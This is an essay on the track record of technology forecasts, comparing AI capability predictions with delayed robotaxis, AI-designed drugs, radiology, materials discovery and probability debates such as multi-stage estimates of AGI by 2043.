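Benchmarks tend to test work that a computer can grade. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's research tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many projects running at once. A model can match human experts on the test without being able to run a laboratory. The olympiad's problems are even more clearly defined, because each has a solution that the examiners already know.

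Open problems in mathematics avoid some of these weaknesses, since their answers could not have been in the training data. But a program can check a proof, which is a great advantage. A forecaster who wants to extend AI's success in mathematics to another field has to ask how quickly and cheaply people in that field can tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, self-driving cars have to be tested on roads and new medicines in patients.

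A correct proof may also have no immediate use. OpenAI released results on 372 mathematics problems in October 2026, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical application for any of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects some of the results to become valuable once mathematicians understand the new ideas. To understand the Riemann hypothesis result, they would have to extract an explanation from 17 million lines of code.

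People who agree about future test scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected AGI around 2031 when Epoch AI compared his views with those of Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them was how much they thought a high score reveals about progress toward AGI. The AI Digest survey could not settle this disagreement, because people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later forecast the 2025 scores about equally well.

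## AI forecasts that depend on roads, clinics and laboratories

A company can learn how often its driverless cars kill people only by driving them a very long way, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof in hours. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a company needs about that many miles with no deaths to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

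Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Any fatal crash raises the distance required.

### Robotaxis promised for 2019 to 2022

In October 2015 a prototype Google self-driving car carried Steve Mahan, who is blind, through Austin with nobody else inside. Carmakers and taxi companies then promised driverless services within two to five years. Most of these promises failed. Huxiu counted 95 promises, of which 6 were kept, which suggests that the famous failures were typical.

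Brooks (2023) describes what happened to several self-driving car projects. Ford had planned to bring the technology to market in 2021, but it and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. Cruise, owned by General Motors, started a service in San Francisco in 2022 with about 32 cars, which ran late at night in good weather and avoided busy streets. Trips took about twice as long as with a human driver, and Cruise was losing $5 million a day.

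Waymo came much closer to its promise. In 2018 it said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about four years, enough for a million rides a day. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the company now gives more than half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day.

| Forecast | Position by late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 (General Motors) | A small night service in 2022; GM closed Cruise in 2024 | Reached in a smaller form |
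| Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 (Musk) | None by January 2023; a small service since | Not reached |
| A ride-hailing car without a steering wheel in 2021 (Ford) | Argo closed in 2022 | Not reached |
| Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 (Lyft) | A tiny share | Not reached |
| A million rides a day by about 2022 (Waymo) | About 71,000 a day | Reached in a smaller form |

Waymo has 4,488 cars, or 22% of the 20,000 it promised in 2018, but provides 7% of the promised rides. The promise was based on 50 rides per car per day, and each car now averages about 16. In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to state data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

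Waymo's weekly rides have grown about tenfold from around 50,000 in May 2024. If that pace continued, it would reach a million rides a day in late 2029. The wait would then be nearly three times as long as promised, similar to the delays for computer chess and solar modules.

### Rodney Brooks's opposing forecasts

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated forecasts on January 1, 2018, to counter what he saw as hype. He has graded them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

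| Driverless taxi service | Not before | What happened | Brooks's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 | Correct |
| In ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 | Correct |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026 | Correct, graded early |
| With pick-up and drop-off anywhere in a limited area | 2032 | Waymo offers this in several cities | Still open |

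Brooks's forecasts were much better than the companies', but they were also safer. For example, his forecast that a garage where cars park themselves wouldn't happen before 2023 counts as correct even if it never happens. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concedes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall.

Two of Brooks's grades are debatable. He counts the first forecast as correct because he considered the Phoenix service too limited to be meaningful. He leaves the last one, for 2032, open because Waymo's cars still depend on people, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. But he accepts Waymo's service when he grades the 50-city forecast, which is correct whether or not that service counts. If it also counts for the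 2032 forecast, that forecast was too pessimistic by about eight years.

But the human helpers matter as the fleet grows. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and asked staff to confirm what to do at some of them. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make money. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

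### Safer on average, banned from freeways

Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries, than human drivers would have over the same distance on similar streets. The 95% figure implies about three crashes with serious injuries where human drivers would have had 58.

An independent study supports the first figure. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an institute that American car insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

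Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars later had problems. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). This was the second halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars because some had entered freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

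*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two more recalls followed, each apparently covering the whole fleet. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none involving a collision or injury. Its cars gave roughly 3 million rides in that time, most on city streets.

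A model that failed one question in 260,000 would have a nearly perfect test score, but a similar failure rate on the road was enough for a ban, because each failure put a car near unprotected workers. People who forecast robotaxis from impressive test drives in 2016 were looking at average performance, whereas regulators have to consider rare cases that the tests didn't include.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

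In November 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans. He said it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, then added that it might take ten, a period that ended last month.

AI met even the five-year deadline on some narrow tasks. In 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google reported that their system outperformed all six radiologists it was compared with at reading mammograms (breast X-rays). A later trial in Swedish clinics, MASAI, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two radiologists per scan, and had 44% fewer readings to do.

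AI took longer to perform well across the whole range of scans. On a set of 50 difficult cases in September 2025, radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best general-purpose AI model 30%. The AI score was out of date within two months, when a newer model reached 51%, ahead of radiologists in training.

Employment of radiologists rose, although Hinton had expected it to fall. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American programs offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. Average pay was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses AI heavily, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

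Part of the explanation is that reading images takes up only about 36% of radiologists' time, according to one study that Mousa cites. They also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and teach. If AI halved the reading time, it would free 18% of the working day:

time needed = 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82

A 22% rise in patients would then fill the day again, and doctors tend to order more scans when they are cheaper and faster. Hospitals and insurers have also been reluctant to let software issue a diagnosis without a doctor responsible for it.

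In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His forecast of what AI could do came true in a narrower form, but his advice to stop training radiologists was much worse. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if American hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the country would now be missing five classes of about 1,000 each, or roughly one in eight of its radiologists.

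### AI-designed drugs

Companies that design drugs with AI have made the early steps faster. To treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target and a molecule to block it. The company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, which usually takes several years.

The drug, rentosertib, then had to go through human trials like any other. Insilico published its first phase II results in June 2025, about six years after the project began. Over 12 weeks, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. That is promising, but only 18 patients received the highest dose and 17 the placebo. The drug still needed a larger and longer trial.

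Other leading candidates have had mixed results:

- DSP-1181, which the British company Exscientia promoted in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took less than a year to design. Its developers dropped it after phase I.
- REC-994, which Recursion found by using AI to analyze images of cells, looked hopeful in phase II. Longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and the company dropped it in 2025.
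- Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, succeeded in phase III in December 2025. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of physics as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed phase I, far more than usual, but only 4 of 10 had passed phase II, which was close to the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The pattern still makes sense, because AI is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, which helps in phase I. Phase II depends more on whether blocking the chosen protein helps the patient, and if it doesn't, even a perfectly designed molecule will fail.

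| Forecast | Position | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments for 100 genetic diseases by 2025 (Recursion) | No approved drug by that date | Not reached |
| First drugs from Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind sister company, in trials by the end of 2025 (Demis Hassabis) | In January 2026 the company moved the date to the end of 2026 | Late at best |
| Rentosertib approved by the end of the decade (Insilico) | – | Not yet due |

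AI helped much sooner when most of the slow steps were already complete. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19, and picked baricitinib, an arthritis pill. American regulators authorized it for hospital patients that November. Doctors already knew its dose and side effects, factories already made it, and the pandemic supplied patients for the trials.

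### Crystals in a database

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which 381,000 looked stable enough to try making. The company compared the predictions to nearly 800 years of knowledge. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the crystals independently.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for ordinary use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling a predicted crystal a material before anyone had shown it was useful. As with Drexler's molecular gears, a structure that had been calculated still had to be made.

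The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was an attempt to close that gap. Its team reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, with AI planning the recipes and robots mixing and heating the powders. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

The main problem was disorder. The computer had predicted crystals in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions, but in real crystals, similar metals often mix at random across the same positions. For about two-thirds of the claimed successes, chemists already knew a mixed version. The A-Lab identified its products by comparing their X-ray patterns with the predicted ones, and its automated analysis could not reliably distinguish the ordered version from the mixed one. The team defended its claim that the robots could make compounds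 without human help, but accepted that a human expert could analyze the patterns better.

Even if every result had held up, A-Lab's speed would have been a constraint. At 58 targets every 17 days, one A-Lab would need about 300 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. A thousand such laboratories could do it in four months, but they would have to be built first. Even after the crystals were made, commercial use could be far off, because a new material typically takes about 20 years to go from discovery to a commercial product.

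### A century of medicine in a decade

The leaders of two AI companies expect AI to do far more in medicine than speed up projects like these. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He expected this to include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. Hassabis told the American television program *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so.

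Neither forecast has reached its deadline. Amodei's forecast period begins only when powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026, so his forecast is conditional in the same way as the 1976 fusion plan.

Hassabis and Amodei both separate what AI can speed up from what it can't. Hassabis said that designing a drug could take months or even weeks instead of years. He has also suggested that regulators might drop some tests once AI's predictions have a good record, so the first AI-designed drugs would still have to go through all of them. Amodei said that intelligence alone cannot make cells and animals grow faster, supply data that do not exist yet, or quickly change laws and habits. He expected AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing better measuring tools.

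He argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drug works only slightly, so researchers need a lot of patients to tell its effect from chance. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Smaller trials would take less time to recruit, but researchers would still have to wait 15 years to learn whether a treatment prevents dementia over that period, unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts it.

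A simple calculation shows how much depends on these later steps. Suppose a drug takes 12 years from first idea to approval, with 4 years for discovery and 8 for everything after it. If AI removes 90% of the discovery phase, the total falls by 3.6 years:

new total = 0.1 × 4 + 8 = 8.4 years

| Change | Discovery | Later steps | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | – |
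| AI removes 90% of discovery | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.4 times |
| Discovery becomes instant | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 times |
| AI removes 90% of discovery, and later steps take half as long | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 2.7 times |
| Every step takes 90% less time | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10 times |

Only the last row matches the tenfold compression that Amodei predicted. The Covid-19 vaccines managed something like it, but under exceptional conditions.

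However, the calculation measures the wait for a single drug, and Amodei's forecast is about the total amount of progress. If AI let companies start testing ten times as many good drugs at once, ten times as many would reach patients each year, after a delay of 8.4 years. AI could also double the number of approvals by doubling the phase II pass rate, even if no trial became shorter. So progress could increase tenfold without trials becoming ten times faster, but most of the increase would come near the end of Amodei's five to ten years or later. The increase would also require ten times as many trial patients, doctors and clinics.

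Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

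A laboratory's backlog grows whenever ideas come faster than it can test them. A group that thinks of ten testable ideas a month and tests eight adds two to its backlog. If AI doubles the ideas to 20 and raises the tests to ten, the group runs 25% more tests, but its backlog grows five times as fast. These are scientists' own impressions, and a longer backlog is not necessarily bad. If AI can also pick out the ideas most likely to work, the same ten tests will produce more discoveries. Animal tests once failed to pick out the stroke drugs that would work, so medical researchers have good reason to check whether AI's rankings predict results in patients.

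## Whether AI capability forecasts belong with the delayed technologies

Forecasts about robotaxis and AI-designed drugs ran late for much the same reasons as forecasts about graphene and gene therapy, so it is fair to group them with the slow technologies. Capability forecasts are harder to place. Many came true early, but people who distrust them argue that they deserve the same discount anyway. Their argument has four premises:

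1. People who forecast powerful AI often gain from being optimistic.
2. False alarms are normal in science.
3. Demonstrations rarely become products on schedule.
4. Some of the same people were wrong about nanotechnology.

### Forecasters with a stake

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) groups AGI with nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces, whose promoters always describe them as almost within reach. Most hype fades when a product disappoints, but what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype" lasts longer because its promises concern a distant, loosely defined future that nobody can check in the meantime. Such promises can still attract money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, a record for a private technology start-up, even though researchers disagreed about what AGI was.

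A financial stake gives someone a reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't show how much they did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted less AI progress than the experts did, and their predictions were less accurate. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic about AI's test scores and the problems it would solve.

Those forecasts had clear resolution criteria, which promises of AGI often lack. Belsunces Gonçalves accepts that AI has produced tangible results and calls only AGI "almost entirely speculative". But some AGI forecasts have dates and definitions. The paper cites DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and LEAP's definition of AGI includes a limit on cost.

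Belsunces Gonçalves also counts warnings of human extinction as part of the hype. If promises and warnings both count, the theory fits almost anything a company leader might say about AGI, so it can't be used to tell good estimates from bad ones. A founder's financial interest is a good reason to distrust a date for an undefined AGI, but not to discount a test-score forecast from someone with nothing to gain.

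### False alarms and slow products

Someone who dismissed every exciting announcement would usually be right. Only five of the 101 medical promises from 1979–1983 had led to a licensed treatment about 20 years later, and LK-99 turned out not to be a superconductor.

However, a low success rate matters much less once other people have checked the claim. Suppose 5% of announced breakthroughs are real, and an independent test gives the right answer 95% of the time. A claim that passes one test has a 50% chance of being real, and one that passes two independent tests has a 95% chance. Volunteers certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day.

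Dismissing a field as hype is also a forecast, and it can be wrong. On the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal described AI as drowning in unjustified hype, arguing that progress in language models seemed to be slowing as companies ran out of public data and that few projects had a path to steady profits. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the slowdown did not happen. The doubts about profits have held up better because the largest AI companies still lose money.

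The claim that products arrive slowly has stronger support. The forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* argues that no field has gone from having no agreed theory to having engineers who have mastered the technology in only seven years. Nuclear fission came close. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, Enrico Fermi's reactor ran four years later, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. But physicists already had a good theory of the nucleus, whereas nobody has an agreed theory of intelligence.

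Engineers may not need a full theory of how a technology works to improve it. They developed superconducting tape without one, and language models improved enormously before anyone could fully explain them.

A capability forecast usually comes true once someone demonstrates the capability, so delays in turning it into a product don't count against the forecast. Forecasts of AGI, however, often include a price, so they are partly forecasts of a competitive product. Commenters on Muehlhauser's post *Overconfident Pessimism* discuss flying cars as an example of the difference between a demonstration and a product. Engineers have built aircraft that can drive on roads, but nobody has built a cheap one that millions of ordinary drivers could fly safely.

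*Futurism's Track Record* gives Muehlhauser's impressions from tracking down many old predictions. Futurists had judged fairly well what would become possible, but they often expected it too soon. Educated opinion of the time almost always underestimated what would become possible. If his impressions are right, AI forecasters' dates need more correction than their claims about what can be done.

### The same people on nanotechnology

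Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known forecasters of catastrophe from AI, once expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) cites this and other failed predictions to argue against giving his estimates special weight. In 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that an AI built by his own small team would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making the crucial breakthrough with little computing power. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

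K. Eric Drexler, who now writes about AI, has a similar record. According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he came last in an evaluation of forecasts that seven futurists made in 1995. He had expected that by 2026 there would be working assemblers, revived cryonics patients, minds uploaded to computers, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

Garfinkel concedes that he picked Yudkowsky's misses and that a complete record would look better. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he described the 2001 dates as only a guess that depended heavily on funding. In a follow-up to his post, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly. The commenter who criticized Drexler also credits him with a good 1986 forecast of a global hypertext system.

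Even a complete record would show only how far to trust these two people. Hundreds of researchers, economists and superforecasters answer surveys about AI, so removing two would barely change the median. Examining how forecasters work is more useful. *Futurist predictions*, a review of several futurists' records, found that those who relied on one big idea or never seriously reviewed their mistakes did poorly.

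Whether the comparison with AI holds also depends on why nanotechnology stalled. A discussion of *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* offers two explanations: nobody made a major effort, and Drexler underestimated how much basic science was missing. The first has little bearing on AI, which has plenty of money and staff, but AGI could be late for the second reason.

### Why AI might belong in a different class

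AI already has paying customers, whereas nobody has sold fusion power. Revenue can pay for the next model, as sales of camcorder batteries helped pay for better batteries. But sales of one product are weak evidence that a more ambitious one will follow. Chlorella found a market as an ingredient in Yakult but never became a staple food. Belsunces Gonçalves likewise argues that AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of today's AI. The comparison with chlorella is imperfect because chlorella's uses stayed narrow for decades, while the range of work AI systems can do has kept growing.

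Engineers can also train a small model, test it and change the design within days, and copying a finished model takes minutes. Every copy is as capable as the original, so AI avoids the problem of the Tokyo ponds, which grew algae far more slowly than the experimental cultures did. But each copy needs its own chips and electricity, and quick trials help only if someone can quickly tell whether the model's answers are right.

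Progress in AI is also easy to measure, at least on tests. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the length of the software tasks that AI can complete was growing at or somewhat above its earlier trend. The post considers a scenario in which that length doubles every 170 days. At that pace, AI would go from METR's result of about three hours in May 2026 to a month of skilled work, about 167 hours, around the beginning of 2029.

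Fusion researchers had a good measure too. Their trend lasted 25 years and then stopped when the next machine would have cost billions. Going from three hours to a month would take nearly six doublings. If each doubling required twice as much computing power, the total requirement would rise about 54-fold. If better algorithms also halved the requirement every 16 months, as they did for the image-recognition test that Davidson used, developers would still need about 13 times as much computing power as today. Twice the power per doubling is only an illustrative assumption, but any forecast based on the trend needs some estimate of what continuing it would require.

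Redwood Research also saw signs of diminishing returns. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, seemed to be bringing smaller gains than before. Companies had not relied on reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, long enough to show that its gains would continue.

Even a steady trend in test results may not carry over to ordinary work. The *AI 2027* group now tries to forecast a milestone closer to ordinary work, the "automated coder", which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that its forecast dates have moved slightly earlier and that its evidence has improved, including on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up work.

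People who would exclude AI also object that fusion, graphene and assemblers are on the list because they disappointed. A list chosen that way can't supply a failure rate. But Funk and Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did not choose forecasts by their outcomes, and they still found few successes. A better argument for exclusion is that forecasts about computing or information did better than the rest in both collections that compared fields. That argument applies to capability forecasts, which are about computing, but less clearly to a forecast that AI will cure diseases, which is also about medicine.

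### Whether the outside view beats detailed argument

In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw also argued that looking at similar cases is far more reliable than reasoning about the details, even when the right class is hard to find. Yudkowsky replied that this works when a forecaster has a dozen past cases that are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. For example, people can predict how long their Christmas shopping will take from how long it took in previous years. But someone forecasting 20 years ahead can choose from a hundred possible classes, and Yudkowsky argued that choosing one amounts to assuming the conclusion.

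Another commenter, Larks, gave examples of longer-term forecasts for which past cases had been a good guide. People had repeatedly expected coal or food to run out, a recession to end capitalism, or one political party to stay in power permanently. Someone going by previous decades would have correctly expected none of this to happen. Yudkowsky accepted these as good examples, though perhaps cherry-picked, and asked what someone taking the outside view would have predicted about nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing.

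All these examples are consistent with Yudkowsky's rule. Recessions and elections happen often enough to provide close comparisons, but the first moon landing had no precedent. AI forecasts differ from one another in the same way. A forecaster can compare a new benchmark with dozens of older ones, but has no earlier AGI to use as a comparison when predicting the first.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) objects to the term because people use it for very different methods, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, adding time to correct for optimism, and doubting an idea because it sounds strange. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The outside view's good reputation comes from reference classes, so he thinks the other methods get undeserved credibility from sharing the name. For example, someone who doubles every AI forecast because "things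 take longer than people expect" has chosen the factor of two by intuition.

Most comparisons of AI with graphene or fusion are analogies by Kokotajlo's standard, because they rely on fewer cases and looser similarities than reference classes do. An analogy can suggest where a forecast might fail, but it can't supply a reliable percentage. Kokotajlo still recommends real reference classes and gives Davidson's as an example. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, so detailed arguments can also be too optimistic.

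### Why ignorance widens a forecast in both directions

Muehlhauser noticed that leading scientists would agree the future is very hard to predict, then state confidently that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away. He argues in *Overconfident Pessimism* that these two claims are inconsistent. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for 50 years, but they flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", nine years before Fermi's reactor.

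Suppose a forecaster's median estimate for some AI ability is 20 years, with a 10% chance of less than 10 years and a 10% chance of more than 40. The forecaster then learns that the method behind the estimate is much less reliable than it seemed. Doubling the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale would widen the range from 10–40 years to 5–80 years. If the forecast follows a bell curve on that scale, the chance of a wait under 10 years rises from 10% to 26%, and so does the chance of a wait over 40 years.

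AI companies and founders kept only about 10% of their dated promises on time. This evidence of bias is a reason to move their dates later, while the observation that nobody understands how to build AGI is a reason to widen the range of dates. People who discount AI forecasts often use that observation to justify a later date.

Most people's ranges are too narrow. Muehlhauser cites research in which people's 80% confidence ranges contained the right answer only 30–40% of the time. This rose to nearly 60% when people had to consider the low and high ends separately.

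A reader asked how Muehlhauser could call the scientists overconfident without counting their pessimistic predictions that came true. Muehlhauser agreed and withdrew the accusation, but he still thought it inconsistent to claim not to know when a technology will arrive while insisting that it is at least some number of years away. Confident pessimism can be justified when there is a specific reason for it, as with a perpetual-motion machine, which would violate known laws of physics.

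### Ten conditions multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached an extremely low estimate by listing specific obstacles. They define transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They then list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each one, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

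| Condition by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay AGI past 2043 | 70% |
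| Problems caused by AI do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Davidson's method gives a much higher figure. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post about the burden of proof in this debate, quotes his estimates of 8% by 2036 and 13% by 2060, which suggest roughly 10% by 2043.

The 0.4% estimate is low partly because it uses a demanding definition of transformative AGI. In the discussion of the paper's forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Sanders wrote that a looser definition would have produced a higher probability. He expected AI to become "wildly more powerful" over the next few decades. The 0.4% is therefore partly a forecast about prices, robots and factories, and using it to discount a forecast about test scores would be misleading.

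Sanders's main argument was about slow feedback. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and determine the winner at once, so an AI can practice millions of games overnight. Simulations of traffic are imperfect, and real collisions are an expensive way to learn. Companies can run a million copies of their driving software in simulation, but they still have to send fleets onto real roads. Sanders also found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error with children.

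The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. A company can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once, and Christiano thought 10,000 copies could cut learning time at least tenfold. An AI that became good at research could also speed up the development of better AI and robots before it had learned any physical job. In his view, self-driving cars were late mostly because no algorithm yet learned as well as a human does. Sanders accepted that AI research might offer a way around the feedback problem, and thought they disagreed most about how fast AI could improve itself.

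Christiano also objected to the multiplication. He compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five bell-curve variables is above average by requiring every one of them to be above average. If the five are independent, the chance that all are above average is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, but their sum has a 50% chance of being above average, because a very high value can make up for a low one. Similarly, extremely good algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and a very capable AI could manage with mediocre robots.

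Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities, so each estimate already assumed success at the earlier steps. This answers the charge that they treated related events as independent, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano. In his example, 3% is the correct chance that all five are above average, and the mistake is to require all five.

### When multiplying goes wrong

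Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes an example of the same problem. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had survived four stages, this method implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination, which he did.

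Yudkowsky names three common mistakes:

- People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages succeeded. A Trump who had already won several primaries was a much stronger candidate than he had seemed in August.
- They overlook other routes to the same result.
- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

That last mistake can have a large effect. Moving each of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten probabilities halfway to 100%, so that 60% becomes 80% and 16% becomes 58%, raises their combined probability from 0.4% to 12%. A forecaster who is moderately too cautious at each step can therefore end up with a forecast 30 times too low.

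Multiplying is still correct when every step is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Silver's result is only one case, and candidates with a 2% chance sometimes win. A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Other commenters complained that calling the method a fallacy lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

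People also make the opposite errors. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses how people tend not to multiply the chances in a chain of independent events, the mistake behind the planning fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that listing many ways an event could happen can make it look likely. Ten independent routes to AGI with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one works, but routes that depend on the same missing idea would all fail without it.

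The 2043 forecast is not yet due, but one of its conditions, a limit of $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work, already looks easier to meet. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem cost an estimated $11 or more per agent-hour, though an agent-hour may be worth much more or much less than an hour of human work.

### Updating between two classes

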